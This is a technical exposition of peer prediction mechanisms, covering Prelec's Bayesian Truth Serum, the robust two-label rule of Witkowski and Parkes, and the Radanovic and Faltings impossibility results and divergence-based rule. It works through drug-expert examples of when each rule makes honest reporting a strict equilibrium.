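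The imaginary votes also distort the predictions. With three users, one who had a high experience believes 0.764 but gets the best score by predicting 0.588. The gap closes as the group grows. The formula in the previous subsection, which leaves nobody out, does not have this problem. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that if its two parts have equal weight and the other users are honest, the honest prediction gets the best score in a group of any size. Their proof that honest labels score higher still relies on the large-group limit.

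Logarithms cause trouble in large groups too. A respondent who gives zero probability to a label that somebody uses has a prediction score of minus infinity. Her zero also makes the geometric mean for that label zero, so everyone who reports it earns an infinite information score. Very small predictions can also distort scores. Suppose that in a group of 100 experts, one with mixed evidence predicts a one-in-a-million share of favourable labels instead of 0.34. This lowers her score by about four points on average and raises the information score of every favourable label by 0.127. An expert with mixed evidence who expects this would do better to report "favourable", because the advantage of reporting honestly was only 0.120.

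### The robust version for two labels

Witkowski and Parkes designed a rule that avoids these problems when there are only two possible labels. It works for any group of three or more. Respondents answer the same questions as under Prelec's rule, but the quadratic rule replaces the logarithms. If the labels are "high" and "low", a prediction is a single number, the probability that a peer says "high". The centre pays each respondent as follows.

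1. It picks two other respondents, a *reference* and a peer.
2. It takes the reference's prediction y and calculates δ, the smaller of y and 1 − y. This is the distance from y to the nearer end of the scale.
3. If the respondent says "high", it raises the reference's prediction to y + δ. If she says "low", it lowers the prediction to y − δ.
4. It scores the shifted prediction against the peer's label, and adds the score of the respondent's own prediction against the same label.

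The score for a prediction y is 2y − y² if the peer says "high" and 1 − y² if the peer says "low". This is half the score from the quadratic rule used so far, so it lies between 0 and 1.

In one case of the product example, the respondent and the peer had high experiences, the reference had a low one, and all three report honestly. The reference predicts 0.339, so δ is also 0.339, and the respondent's "high" label raises the prediction to 0.678. Since the peer also reports "high", this earns the respondent 0.896. Her own prediction of 0.764 earns 0.944, for a total of 1.84. Before she knows what the other two saw, she expects her label to earn 0.79 if it is honest and 0.66 if it is false. Prelec's formula gave her an incentive to lie in this same group of three.

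Her label and her prediction each affect only their own score. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, so her best prediction is the honest one. It remains to show that the honest label is also best.

The calculation from the first section shows that someone who believes the peer will say "high" with probability p loses (p − z)² on average if the forecast is z. The respondent cannot choose z freely, because her label gives her only y + δ or y − δ. Saying "high" instead of "low" therefore gains her

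(p − y + δ)² − (p − y − δ)² = 4δ(p − y).

She should say "high" if p is above y and "low" if p is below it. Here p is what she would believe if she knew both her own signal and the reference's, because y reveals the reference's signal when the reference is honest.

Suppose the reference had a high experience, so y is the belief of someone who has seen one high signal. If the respondent also had a high experience, the two high signals together make another high signal more likely than one does, so p is above y. If she had a low experience, her signal makes another high signal less likely, so p is below y. The same reasoning applies if the reference had a low experience. In the product example, the two signals together give these beliefs.

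| Reference's experience | Reference's prediction y | Belief p if the respondent's was high | Belief p if the respondent's was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| Low | 0.339 | 0.664 | 0.172 |

She doesn't know which row applies, but the honest label is better in both, so it is better on average. The argument requires only that an additional high signal always makes further high signals more likely. With two labels, this holds in the standard model whenever the probability of a high signal differs between states, because a high signal shifts belief towards the states where high signals are common.

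The peer has to be a third person. If the centre used the reference's own label as the outcome, knowing the reference's signal would be enough to know the outcome, so the respondent's signal could not change p.

The size of the shift matters less than its direction. In the technical-report version of the paper, Witkowski and Parkes shift the prediction only half as far. By the formula above, this halves the gain from honesty, which is consistent with the expected scores they report, 0.811 for the honest label and 0.748 for the false one. The quadratic rule is essential to the proof, because under it only the distance between forecast and belief affects the expected loss. With the logarithmic rule and the full shift, an honest "high" with a prediction of 0.764 would become a forecast of exactly 1, and the loss would be infinite if the peer said "low".

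Payments in the robust version always lie between 0 and 2, even if someone predicts 0 or 1, so nobody owes the centre money. The centre can also score people in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers immediately, whereas with Prelec's serum it must keep the labels secret until the poll closes. If the centre has at least four respondents and wants to spend a fixed sum, it can leave out one respondent at random, pay the others by the rule and give the remaining money to the one left out. This doesn't change anyone's incentives as long as nobody knows in advance who will be left out.

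### Why three labels are harder

With two labels, a prediction can move only up or down, and each signal moves beliefs towards its own label. With three, the centre could try raising the reference's probability for the label the respondent reports and lowering the other two equally. All three possible shifts would then be the same length, so the one ending nearest to her belief would be towards the label whose probability her signal raised most.

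In the drug example, that can be the wrong label. Mixed evidence always makes the drug more likely to be safe, and each percentage point of extra confidence in safety raises the probability of a favourable report by 0.4 points and that of a mixed report by only 0.1. For instance, if the reference also found mixed evidence, the reference predicts 0.340, 0.260 and 0.400 for the three labels. The respondent's own mixed evidence would change these to 0.377, 0.269 and 0.354. The probability of "favourable" rises most, so the respondent would report "favourable", and would do so whatever the reference had found.

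Choosing a better shift cannot solve the problem in general. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, prove that when there are three or more labels, no rule that scores the label and the prediction separately can guarantee honesty unless it restricts what respondents may believe.

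## The 2013 impossibility results and the first rule for more than two labels

Asking for predictions is burdensome, since a respondent facing ten labels must supply ten probabilities. But Radanovic and Faltings also prove in their 2013 paper that a centre that doesn't know the prior can't do without predictions. This theorem and the one about scoring labels and predictions separately both apply when the rule has to work for every belief respondents might hold, so the rest of the paper looks for restrictions on beliefs that make honesty achievable.

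### Why a label alone is not enough

Suppose a pollster asks a yes-or-no question and pays each respondent based on her answer and one peer's. Respondents whose true answer is yes think a peer will say yes with probability 0.4, and those whose true answer is no think so with probability 0.2. With yes listed first, their posteriors are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8).

These beliefs satisfy the *self-predicting condition*, which means that people who observed a label consider it more probable for a peer than people who observed anything else do. In symbols, q_a(a) > q_s(a) for every label a and every other signal s. Here, people who would say yes give yes a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.2 among those who would say no, and people who would say no give no a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.6 among those who would say yes.

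Let Δ_yes be the extra pay for saying yes instead of no when the peer says yes, and let Δ_no be the same difference when the peer says no. A respondent who gives probability p to the peer saying yes can expect to gain

G(p) = pΔ_yes + (1 − p)Δ_no

by saying yes. Honesty requires G(0.4) > 0 and G(0.2) < 0.

In a second population, the labels are exchanged, so the posteriors are (0.8, 0.2) for those whose true answer is yes and (0.6, 0.4) for those whose true answer is no. The self-predicting condition still holds, and honesty now requires G(0.8) > 0 and G(0.6) < 0. But the graph of G is a straight line, so if it is below zero at 0.2 and above zero at 0.4, it is rising and cannot be below zero at 0.6. Whatever the pollster pays, honesty cannot be strictly best in both populations.

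He could reward truthful answers if he knew which population he was polling. In the first population, he could pay 0.7 for a match on yes and 0.3 for a match on no, which makes G(p) = p − 0.3. In the second, he could swap the two amounts. The beliefs are also reasonable, since Bayesian respondents hold them if the prior probability of yes is 25 per cent in the first population and 75 per cent in the second.

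Jurca and Faltings had already proved a closely related theorem in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (2011). The paper deals with questions such as how much the economy would grow if interest rates rose by half a point, which nobody can check if rates stay where they are. The proof uses two groups with different priors. Suppose people in one town start out as if they had heard two people say yes and three say no, and people in another as if they had heard three say yes and two say no. (Statisticians call beliefs of this form Dirichlet distributions.) A resident of the first town whose own answer is yes now counts three of each, and so does a resident of the second town whose own answer is no. The two have identical beliefs about everyone else's answers, so any given report has the same expected payment for both. No payment rule can therefore make yes the only best report for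 one and no the only best report for the other. Jurca and Faltings state the result for payments based on one peer, but the argument works for any number.

Waggoner and Chen published a broader theorem in the same year as Radanovic and Faltings. It covers every kind of report, including predictions, if the rule must work for all possible information. Their counterexample is an expert whose peers know nothing and therefore report the same thing in every state. She can learn nothing about their reports from her signal, so stochastic relevance fails. Radanovic and Faltings assume stochastic relevance, so their impossibility results include some cases in which peers' reports do carry the necessary information.

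### When matching is enough

If every posterior that can follow a yes lies above some cut-off and every posterior that can follow a no lies below it, the pollster can use a label-only rule with payments set so that G crosses zero at the cut-off. With more labels, the cut-off becomes a set of flat boundaries that divide all possible posteriors into one region per label. According to *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017), Frongillo and Witkowski proved that a truthful label-only rule exists exactly when the posteriors allowed after each label fit inside the corresponding region of a *power diagram*. In such a diagram, each label has a point and a weight, and each posterior belongs to the label for which the squared distance to the point minus the weight is smallest.

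The simplest choice is to assign each posterior to its most probable label. This corresponds to *output agreement*, which pays a fixed amount if two labels match and nothing otherwise. A respondent with signal s who reports a then expects q_s(a) times that amount, so honesty is strictly best if her own label is always the one she considers most likely for a peer. Radanovic and Faltings call this the self-dominant condition. It is reasonable if, for example, several people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) point out in *Peer Truth Serum* that respondents do not need a common prior, because each of them only compares probabilities within her own posterior.

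Output agreement is popular, even though the condition fails for drug experts with mixed evidence and for the dissatisfied eBay buyer described earlier. In the ESP Game, two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. The game has produced labels for more than a hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen explain its success by proving that such rules have a strict equilibrium in which players give the best answer based on what is common knowledge between them. That is useful for deciding whether a picture shows a dog, but it can waste expertise.

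They illustrate the waste with three possible situations, which have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer is "star" in the first and "triangle" in the other two. Player 1 can tell the first situation from the others, so she always knows the right answer. Player 2 can only tell whether the third situation holds. When it does not, "star" is slightly more likely to be right (0.53), so an honest player 2 says "star". When player 1 knows the answer is "triangle", she gives probability 0.58 to the second situation, in which player 2 will say "star", so she says "star" too. Player 2 responds by always saying "star". Both players then keep giving an answer that is wrong 60 per cent of the time, even though player 1 always knows the right one.

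Jurca and Faltings propose a scheme that tolerates lies as long as they don't distort the final tally. The pollster publishes a running tally, and people avoid answers that it already overstates. Suppose respondents expect shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for three answers, but the tally starts at a third each. Someone who believes in the third answer might report one of the others, which moves the tally closer to what respondents expect. Once the tally is close to their prior, honesty becomes an equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings prove that the published shares then converge on the true ones, although some individual answers are false.

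### Why a separate prediction is not enough either

If the centre does collect predictions, the easiest way to use them is to pay for the label and the prediction separately. Radanovic and Faltings call a rule *decomposable* if the payment is the sum of an information score, which does not depend on the respondent's own prediction, and a prediction score, which does not depend on her own label. Both scores may use anything her peers report. The robust rule for two labels has this form, and Prelec's serum approaches it as the group grows.

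Any strictly proper scoring rule applied to a peer's label works as the prediction score. The information score must make the honest label strictly best. The centre has more information than in the previous theorem, because an honest peer's prediction reveals that peer's whole posterior. For Bayesian respondents with two labels, this extra information is enough to design such a score.

To see why it can fail with three, call the labels a, b and c. Let g(t) be the extra information score for saying a instead of b when the peer honestly reports label t and prediction q_t. This number can depend on t and q_t, but not on the posteriors that follow other signals, because the peer does not report those. Respondents with signal a must expect to gain by saying a, and respondents with signal b must expect to lose by it:

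Σ q_a(t) g(t) > 0 > Σ q_b(t) g(t).

It follows that Σ (q_a(t) − q_b(t)) g(t) > 0.

Suppose q_a = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and q_b = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and let q_c be any third distribution. Since q_a and q_b give label b the same probability, g(b) drops out of the inequality, which becomes −0.1g(a) + 0.1g(c) > 0. So g(c) must be larger than g(a).

If q_b changes to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) while q_a and q_c stay the same, peers with signals a and c report what they did before, so g(a) and g(c) keep their values. But the inequality is now 0.1g(a) − 0.1g(c) > 0, which requires g(a) to be larger than g(c). No information score can meet both requirements. Only a peer with signal b could reveal which case holds, but she doesn't help because respondents with signals a and b consider such a peer equally likely.

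Radanovic and Faltings reduce payments based on several peers to this case. However, their proof relies on allowing respondents to hold beliefs that violate Bayes' rule. For Bayesian respondents with a common prior, the posteriors after a and c determine the ratio of the probabilities of a and c in the posterior after b. That ratio is 4 to 3 in the first set of beliefs and 2 to 5 in the second, so such respondents could hold at most one of the two.

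The theorem is therefore compatible with Prelec's result. In a very large group, his serum is decomposable and rewards honesty for any number of labels, but he assumes that respondents are Bayesian and that their signals are independent given the state. The proof does not settle whether a decomposable rule can work for all such respondents in a small group.

Given the theorem, a designer can either assume restrictions on respondents' beliefs or stop paying separately for the label and the prediction. Radanovic and Faltings restricted beliefs in 2013. In 2014, they introduced a rule in which the payment for a label also depends on the respondent's own prediction.

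### The multi-valued robust Bayesian Truth Serum

Their rule pays respondent i by comparing her with a single peer j. If i reports label x_i and prediction y_i, and the peer reports x_j and y_j, she receives

1/y_j(x_i) if x_i = x_j, and 0 otherwise, plus R(y_i, x_j).

The first part rewards her for agreeing with the peer, and the reward is larger when the peer considered the shared label unlikely. A match scores 4 if the peer predicted that label with probability 0.25, and 2 if the peer predicted it with probability 0.5. The second part is a strictly proper score for her prediction.

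Suppose the peer is honest and a respondent with signal s reports a. They match if the peer also observed a, which has probability q_s(a). In that case the peer's prediction is q_a, so the payment is 1/q_a(a). The expected information score is therefore

q_s(a) / q_a(a).

An honest label gives exactly 1, whatever the signal. A false label a gives less than 1 if q_s(a) < q_a(a), which the self-predicting condition guarantees for every false label. Since the strictly proper score makes the honest prediction uniquely best, honesty is a strict equilibrium. The same formula shows that this particular rule needs the condition, because whenever it fails, some false label scores at least as well as the honest one.

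In Radanovic and Faltings's example, the posteriors are as follows.

| Signal | Peer saw 0 | Peer saw 1 | Peer saw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Someone who observed 0 expects 0.3/0.3 = 1 for saying 0, 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for saying 1, and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for saying 2. Under output agreement she would have said 1, her peer's most likely label. No common prior could produce this table by Bayes' rule, but the proof only requires the largest number in each column to be on the diagonal.

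Witkowski and Parkes proved, in a lemma for their robust rule, that Bayesian respondents in the standard model always satisfy the condition when there are two labels. The multi-valued rule therefore covers their setting and needs two respondents instead of three.

For more labels, Radanovic and Faltings argue that the condition applies widely, giving the example of customers who report whether a restaurant's service was slow, normal or fast. Suppose each customer starts out as if she had seen two slow meals, five normal ones and three fast ones. After a slow meal, her counts are three, five and three, so she still thinks normal service is most likely for the next customer. But she gives slow service a probability of 3/11, while someone whose meal was normal or fast gives it only 2/11. Under the multi-valued rule, she expects a score of 1 for reporting "slow", 0.83 for "normal" and 0.75 for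 "fast". Beliefs built from counts like these always satisfy the condition, because each observation adds only to the count for its own label.

The main practical drawback, which Radanovic and Faltings acknowledge in their 2014 paper, is the size of the payments. If people who observe a rare label give it a probability of only 0.02 for a peer, an honest report of that label pays 50 one time in 50 and nothing otherwise. The average is still 1, but a respondent who dislikes risk may prefer to report a more common label. Payments also have no upper limit, so two friends who both write "mixed" while predicting it with probability 0.001 would each receive 1,000 for the match. If the prediction score runs from 0 to 1, they could each lose at most 1 for the bad predictions. A cap would limit the damage, but it would also push the expected pay for honestly reporting a rare label below 1, which could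 make a lie more attractive.

### Why labels in the middle fail

In the drug example, the rule gives experts these expected information scores when their peers are honest.

| Evidence found | Reports favourable | Reports mixed | Reports unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| Mixed | 0.78 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Unfavourable | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1 |

An expert with favourable evidence expects a higher score if she reports it as mixed. She gives probability 0.283 to a peer having found mixed evidence, while experts who found mixed evidence themselves give only 0.260. The ratio is 1.09, so in her view the rule rewards matches on "mixed" too much.

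If every expert with favourable evidence reports it as mixed, and all experts adjust their predictions accordingly, the result is another strict equilibrium. An expert with favourable evidence then expects an information score of 1.08 for "mixed", 0.48 for "unfavourable" and 0 for "favourable", which nobody reports any more. The regulator can still identify unfavourable evidence, but can no longer distinguish favourable evidence from mixed.

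The failure does not depend on the numbers in the example. Suppose there are two states, and let P_s be the probability that someone with signal s gives to the first one. Her probability for a peer having signal a is

q_s(a) = f(a | 2) + P_s [f(a | 1) − f(a | 2)],

where f(a | z) is again the probability of signal a in state z. For a fixed label a, this is a straight line in P_s. If a is more common in the first state, the line rises, and the people who give a the highest probability are those most confident of the first state. If a is more common in the second state, the line falls, and those least confident of the first state give it the highest probability. If a is equally common in both, the line is flat and everyone gives it the same probability.

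P_s is higher for signals with a higher likelihood ratio f(s | 1)/f(s | 2). If there are three or more signals and their ratios all differ, at least one signal m has neither the highest ratio nor the lowest. People who observed m are then neither the most nor the least confident of the first state, so somebody with a more extreme signal considers m at least as probable as they do. The strict self-predicting condition therefore fails for m. For example, if a product is either good or bad, and higher ratings are always relatively more common for good products, the condition fails for two, three and four stars on a five-star scale.

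The flat case applies to the two referees from the earlier section. Each gives the grade "neutral" a probability of 0.2 whatever she thinks of the paper, so reporting "neutral" always has an expected information score of 0.2/0.2 = 1. Honest reporting has the same expected score, so neither referee has a strict reason to report anything other than "neutral".

More states can help, but only if no signal leads to beliefs about the state that are a weighted average of the beliefs after other signals. If one does, q_s(a) for that signal is the same weighted average of the others' values, so it cannot be larger than all of them and the condition fails again. This is common on rating scales, where a middle grade often reflects some evidence for each end.

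In 2014 Witkowski generalised the method of shifting a reference's prediction. Radanovic and Faltings report that his version requires observing a label to raise that label's probability by more percentage points than any other label's. Mixed evidence also fails this test, as the previous section showed. With two states, at most two labels can pass, because all signals that favour the same state raise the same label the most.

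### Choosing the weights differently

A payment for matching can still work in the drug example if the centre chooses the amounts well. It could pay 1/P(x) for a match on label x, where P is a distribution it announces beforehand, instead of using the peer's prediction. Faltings and colleagues call this rule the Peer Truth Serum and study it when P is close to the respondents' prior. They prove that it supports honesty if observing a label raises that label's probability by a larger factor than any other label's. For Bayesian respondents with a common prior, this is equivalent to the self-predicting condition, because observing signal s multiplies the probability of a by the same factor as observing a multiplies the probability of s.

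If the regulator uses the prior itself, P = (0.30, 0.25, 0.45), the condition fails again, but this time the expert with mixed evidence lies. She expects 0.340/0.30 = 1.13 for reporting "favourable" and 0.260/0.25 = 1.04 for truthfully reporting "mixed". Changing P slightly, to (0.32, 0.23, 0.45), solves the problem. She then expects 1.06 for "favourable" and 1.13 for "mixed", and honesty is also strictly best for the other experts.

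Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, prove that some suitable P always exists when respondents are Bayesian and their signals are stochastically relevant and independent given the state. But by the label-only theorem, no single P suits every prior, so a centre that doesn't know the prior has to search for one. In their method, the centre tries different distributions on successive small groups of respondents and increasingly favours the one under which labels disagree most often. It looks for disagreement because the method assumes that respondents with no incentive to report some label honestly replace it with another, which makes matches more common.

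The search produces some false reports. Radanovic and Faltings prove that their method has an equilibrium in which the expected number of false reports grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of respondents, so their share tends to zero. They also prove that no label-only rule with such limited knowledge can achieve slower growth. The method assumes that respondents are drawn from the same population and that all of them tell the truth whenever honesty is an equilibrium. It also needs a long stream of respondents, so it is of little use to a regulator with only a handful of experts.

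## The divergence-based rule of 2014

The rule that Radanovic and Faltings introduced in 2014 works with two or more respondents and any number of labels, so a regulator with only a handful of experts can use it. Its only assumptions about respondents' beliefs are a common prior and stochastic relevance. The rule penalises a respondent whose label matches her peer's but whose prediction does not. Unlike their 2013 rule, it gives no reward for matching a peer.

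### The score

Respondent i reports a label x_i and a prediction y_i. The centre picks a random peer j, who has reported x_j and y_j, and gives respondent i the score

−1 if x_j = x_i and D(y_i‖y_j) > Θ, and 0 otherwise, plus R(y_i, x_j).

The first part is the information score, which is either 0 or −1. In it, Θ is a threshold that the centre sets in advance, and D is the divergence of a strictly proper rule, here the squared distance. The second part is the usual strictly proper score for predicting the peer's label.

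Suppose Θ is zero. An expert with favourable evidence writes "mixed" but honestly predicts 0.433, 0.283 and 0.283 for the three labels. Her peer found mixed evidence and honestly predicts 0.340, 0.260 and 0.400. Their labels match but their predictions are 0.023 apart, so she loses 1 from her prediction score of 1.218 and keeps 0.218. If she had written "favourable", she would have kept all 1.218.

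The penalty makes sense because an honest prediction depends only on the prior and the respondent's signal. Everyone has the same prior, so two honest people with the same signal must make the same prediction. If their labels agree and their predictions differ, at least one of them has reported something false. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, which arrived at the same idea independently, says that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". The centre can't tell who lied, but an honest respondent won't be penalised as long as her peer is honest too.

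The underlying assumption, as stated in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), is that two people hold the same beliefs about everyone else's signals if and only if they received the same signal. The "if" comes from the common prior and keeps honest people from being penalized. The "only if" is stochastic relevance, which makes lies detectable.

The 2013 theorem on decomposable rules does not apply to this rule, because the payment for a label depends on the respondent's own prediction. In the example from that theorem, people with signal a had the posterior (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and people with signal b had either (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). No separate score for labels could work in both cases. Under the divergence-based rule, someone with signal b who claims a expects to lose 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, because her prediction differs from that of an honest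 peer with signal a. Someone with signal a who claims b expects to lose 0.3 in both cases.

### Why honesty is a strict equilibrium

Suppose the peer is honest, and consider a respondent with signal s who reports label a and prediction y. The peer gives label a with probability q_s(a), and in that event the peer's prediction is q_a. Let V be the prediction score that the respondent would expect if she predicted honestly. Her expected total is then

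V − D(q_s‖y) − q_s(a) · F,

where F is 1 if D(y‖q_a) > Θ and 0 otherwise.

Let Θ = 0. An honest respondent loses nothing from either deduction, since y = q_s and a = s make both divergences zero. If a respondent reports any prediction other than q_s, the first deduction is positive because R is strictly proper. If she predicts honestly but gives a false label, q_s and q_a are different distributions by stochastic relevance, so F is 1 and she loses q_s(a), which is positive because every signal is possible in every state. Every dishonest report therefore incurs a positive deduction, so honesty by everyone is a strict equilibrium for any group of two or more.

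The score needs both of its parts. With the penalty alone, a respondent could pick any label and copy the prediction that goes with it, because the penalty depends only on whether the two match. The rule also needs stochastic relevance, which ensures that different signals lead to different predictions. If two signals led to the same prediction, a respondent could swap their labels without being penalized.

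The proof does not use Bayes' rule or require signals to be independent given the state. It does require different signals to lead to different beliefs about a single peer, so it does not cover the card game described earlier, in which each player can predict only whether the other two cards match. In a table comparing rules for a single question, Kong and Schoenebeck list this one as strictly truthful and able to work with small groups and general symmetric priors. It does not guarantee that the truthful equilibrium pays more than the others.

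For a positive threshold, the same argument works if Θ is smaller than the divergence between the posteriors of any two different signals. Radanovic and Faltings give a slightly more general condition, that Θ must be at least as large as the divergence between the posteriors of two honest people with the same signal, and smaller than the divergence when their signals differ. This allows priors to differ slightly.

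### The drug example

With Θ = 0, the rule never penalises honest experts. An expert who lies about her label can either keep her honest prediction and risk the penalty, or change her prediction to the one that goes with her false label. The table gives her expected loss in each case.

| Evidence found | False label | Cost with an honest prediction | Cost with a matching false prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
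| Favourable | Mixed | 0.283 | 0.023 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 0.283 | 0.157 |
| Mixed | Favourable | 0.340 | 0.023 |
| Mixed | Unfavourable | 0.400 | 0.060 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 0.189 | 0.157 |
| Unfavourable | Mixed | 0.222 | 0.060 |

An expert with favourable evidence who writes "mixed" but predicts honestly expects a penalty of 0.283, the probability that her peer also writes "mixed". Under the 2013 rule, she would have expected to gain from this lie. The new rule also gives the two referees from the earlier example a reason to be honest. A referee who wants to reject the paper but grades it "neutral" now expects to lose 0.2, whereas under the 2013 rule "neutral" always scored as well as the truth.

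The last column shows that the penalty overstates how well the rule deters a careful liar. If the expert with favourable evidence also predicts what someone with mixed evidence would predict, she avoids the penalty and loses only 0.023 from her prediction score. In this example, an expert always loses less by lying consistently than by lying inconsistently. The losses in the last column equal those from lying under the method of Miller and colleagues. The divergence-based rule therefore gives experts the same incentive to be honest as that method, without requiring the regulator to know the prior.

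The rule requires more from the experts, but Radanovic notes that the centre often doesn't need full predictions. It can pick a group of labels and ask only how likely a peer is to report one of them, provided that people with different signals would still give different answers. In the drug example, the regulator could ask for the probability that a peer will report unfavourable evidence. Honest experts would answer 0.283, 0.400 or 0.589, depending on what they found.

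The answers of experts with favourable and mixed evidence, treated as two-outcome forecasts, are 0.027 apart, slightly more than the 0.023 between their full predictions. If the regulator asked about mixed evidence instead, the distance would be only 0.001. Radanovic suggests picking the question at random or using knowledge of the subject to find one that separates honest from false reports well.

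### Choosing the threshold

The threshold Θ is the rule's weak point in practice. With Θ = 0, two predictions count as different if they differ at all, and people often round their probabilities or guess at them. If each person's prediction contains its own small error, any two people who give the same label are penalized, even if both are honest. A person then best avoids the penalty by giving the label that a peer is least likely to give.

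An expert with unfavourable evidence would expect to lose 0.589 by saying so, but only 0.189 by writing "favourable". An expert with favourable evidence would expect to lose 0.433 by telling the truth and 0.283 by choosing either of the other labels. An expert with mixed evidence would still be honest, but only because she thinks "mixed" is the label her peer is least likely to choose.

Raising the threshold protects honest people from small errors, but it also lets some experts lie without penalty. Suppose the regulator sets Θ = 0.03. The posteriors after favourable and mixed evidence are only 0.023 apart, so an expert with either kind of evidence can use either label without risking a penalty. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but no longer a strict one, and the regulator can rely on the reports only to distinguish unfavourable evidence from the rest.

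A threshold below 0.023 also has a cost, because a liar no longer needs to copy the other prediction exactly. She only has to bring hers within the threshold. With the squared distance, if the two posteriors are D apart, the cheapest consistent lie costs

(√D − √Θ)².

For favourable evidence reported as mixed, this is 0.023 when Θ is zero but only 0.0026 when Θ is 0.01.

The best threshold depends on how large people's errors are. Suppose each probability an expert states is typically off by five percentage points, independently of her colleagues' errors. The predictions of two honest experts with the same evidence are then 0.015 apart on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.02 penalises about 26 per cent of honest matches.

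Penalising that many honest matches makes lying the better choice. An expert with favourable evidence is 0.15 less likely to match her peer if she writes "mixed", which lowers her expected penalty by 0.15 times the share of honest matches that are penalised. She loses 0.023 by also predicting as someone with mixed evidence would. Lying therefore improves her expected score once the share exceeds about 15 per cent. With a threshold of 0.02, she expects to lose 0.114 in penalties if she is honest and 0.098 in total if she lies. Raising the threshold to 0.04 cuts the share to 7 per cent and makes honesty the best choice again, even though that threshold would not separate favourable from mixed evidence if everyone predicted exactly. A regulator who doesn't know how careless the experts are cannot tell which threshold to use.

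People who honestly report the same label can also differ in what they have observed. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study respondents whose private information is more detailed than the available labels. In their main example, each person sees the sum of a shared number and a private number, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and should say "high" if the sum is above a cut-off.

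If the centre pays for agreement and sets the cut-off at 0.1, someone who sees 0.11 thinks there is only a 48 per cent chance that a peer's number is above the cut-off, so she says "low". People who see slightly higher numbers then have the same reason to switch, and eventually everyone says "low". Frongillo and colleagues find related problems in several other rules, including the two-label rule of Witkowski and Parkes.

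They do not analyse the divergence-based rule, but it has a problem in the same setting. With the cut-off at 0, someone who sees 2 expects 79 per cent of her peers to say "high", and someone who sees 0.11 expects 52 per cent. Both honestly say "high", yet their predictions are 0.151 apart. Someone who sees −0.11 honestly says "low", but her prediction is only 0.003 from that of the person who sees 0.11. No threshold can be both above 0.151 and below 0.003. With Θ = 0.05, a person who sees 2 and predicts honestly expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying "high" and 0.21 for saying "low", so the people with the strongest evidence have a reason to lie.

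### A penalty that grows with the disagreement

One remedy is to replace the fixed penalty with one that depends on how far apart the predictions are. The rule in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* does this. When the labels match, the respondent loses the divergence between the two predictions, multiplied by a weight that the centre chooses. Radanovic suggests the same change. A rule of this kind needs no threshold, because a small error leads to only a small penalty.

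With the squared distance and a weight of 1, independent errors add the same 0.015 to the expected distance between any two predictions, whether or not the respondent lied. An expert with favourable evidence then expects to lose 0.433 × 0.015 = 0.0065 if she is honest. The lie with the smallest loss is to write "mixed" and predict a value partway between the two posteriors, which loses her 0.0093. Honesty remains best for all three kinds of expert until their errors reach about seven percentage points.

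The drawback is a weaker incentive to tell the truth. If nobody makes errors, the least damaging lie for an expert with favourable evidence lowers her score by 0.005 instead of 0.023, because she can report a compromise between the two predictions and lose only a little for departing from each. A larger weight increases the penalty for that compromise, but also for honest errors. With a weight of 10 and errors of five points, the expert does better by lying.

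### Using a third respondent instead of a threshold

Radanovic and Faltings also give a version with no threshold, which needs at least three respondents. The centre picks a peer j and a further respondent k, and scores respondent i as follows:

−1 if x_j = x_i, x_k ≠ x_i and D(y_i‖y_j) > D(y_i‖y_k), and 0 otherwise, plus R(y_i, x_j).

The rule penalises a respondent if she gives the same label as j and a different one from k, but her prediction is closer to k's than to j's. This never happens if everyone is honest and predicts exactly, because respondents with the same signal then make identical predictions. If she has signal s but reports a, it happens at least whenever j has signal a and k has signal s. That combination always has a positive probability, so a false label with an honest prediction carries an expected penalty, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

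Suppose an expert with favourable evidence writes "mixed" and predicts honestly. She is penalised only if the peer found mixed evidence and the third expert found favourable evidence. The probability of this, given her own evidence, is

0.833 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.167 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.128,

less than half the 0.283 she risked before. A third expert with unfavourable evidence does not help to catch her, because her prediction is closer to the mixed posterior than to the unfavourable one.

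The expert also loses less by telling a consistent lie. She only has to move her prediction halfway towards the mixed posterior, rather than copy it, because at that point she is no closer to honest experts with favourable evidence than to those with mixed evidence. Her loss falls to a quarter of the previous amount, from 0.023 to 0.0057.

In exchange, the regulator does not have to guess how large people's errors are. Small errors do no harm as long as an honest expert's prediction stays closer to the predictions of colleagues with the same evidence than to those of colleagues with different evidence. Large errors can still reverse the comparison, most easily between favourable and mixed evidence, where the posteriors are closest.

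### Keeping payments within a budget

Payments under the divergence-based rule have fixed limits, unlike those under the 2013 rule. The quadratic score R is between 0 and 2, and the penalty takes away at most 1, so the total score τ is between −1 and 2. If the centre pays α(τ + 1) for some positive number α, every payment is between 0 and 3α, and nobody can end up owing money. With n respondents and a budget of β, the centre can set

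α = β/(3n)

and be certain not to overspend.

If the regulator has ten experts and $3,000, α is $100 and each expert receives between $0 and $300. Honest experts receive about $238 on average. An expert with favourable evidence who switches both her label and her prediction to those for mixed evidence receives $2.29 less on average.

The regulator needs an α of about $44 to outweigh an outside gain of one dollar from that lie, as with the method of Miller and colleagues. The average payment is about $104 per expert, compared with $61 under that method before any reduction. The difference is the extra α that the regulator adds to every score so that no expert can owe money, even one who gives one label and predicts another with certainty.

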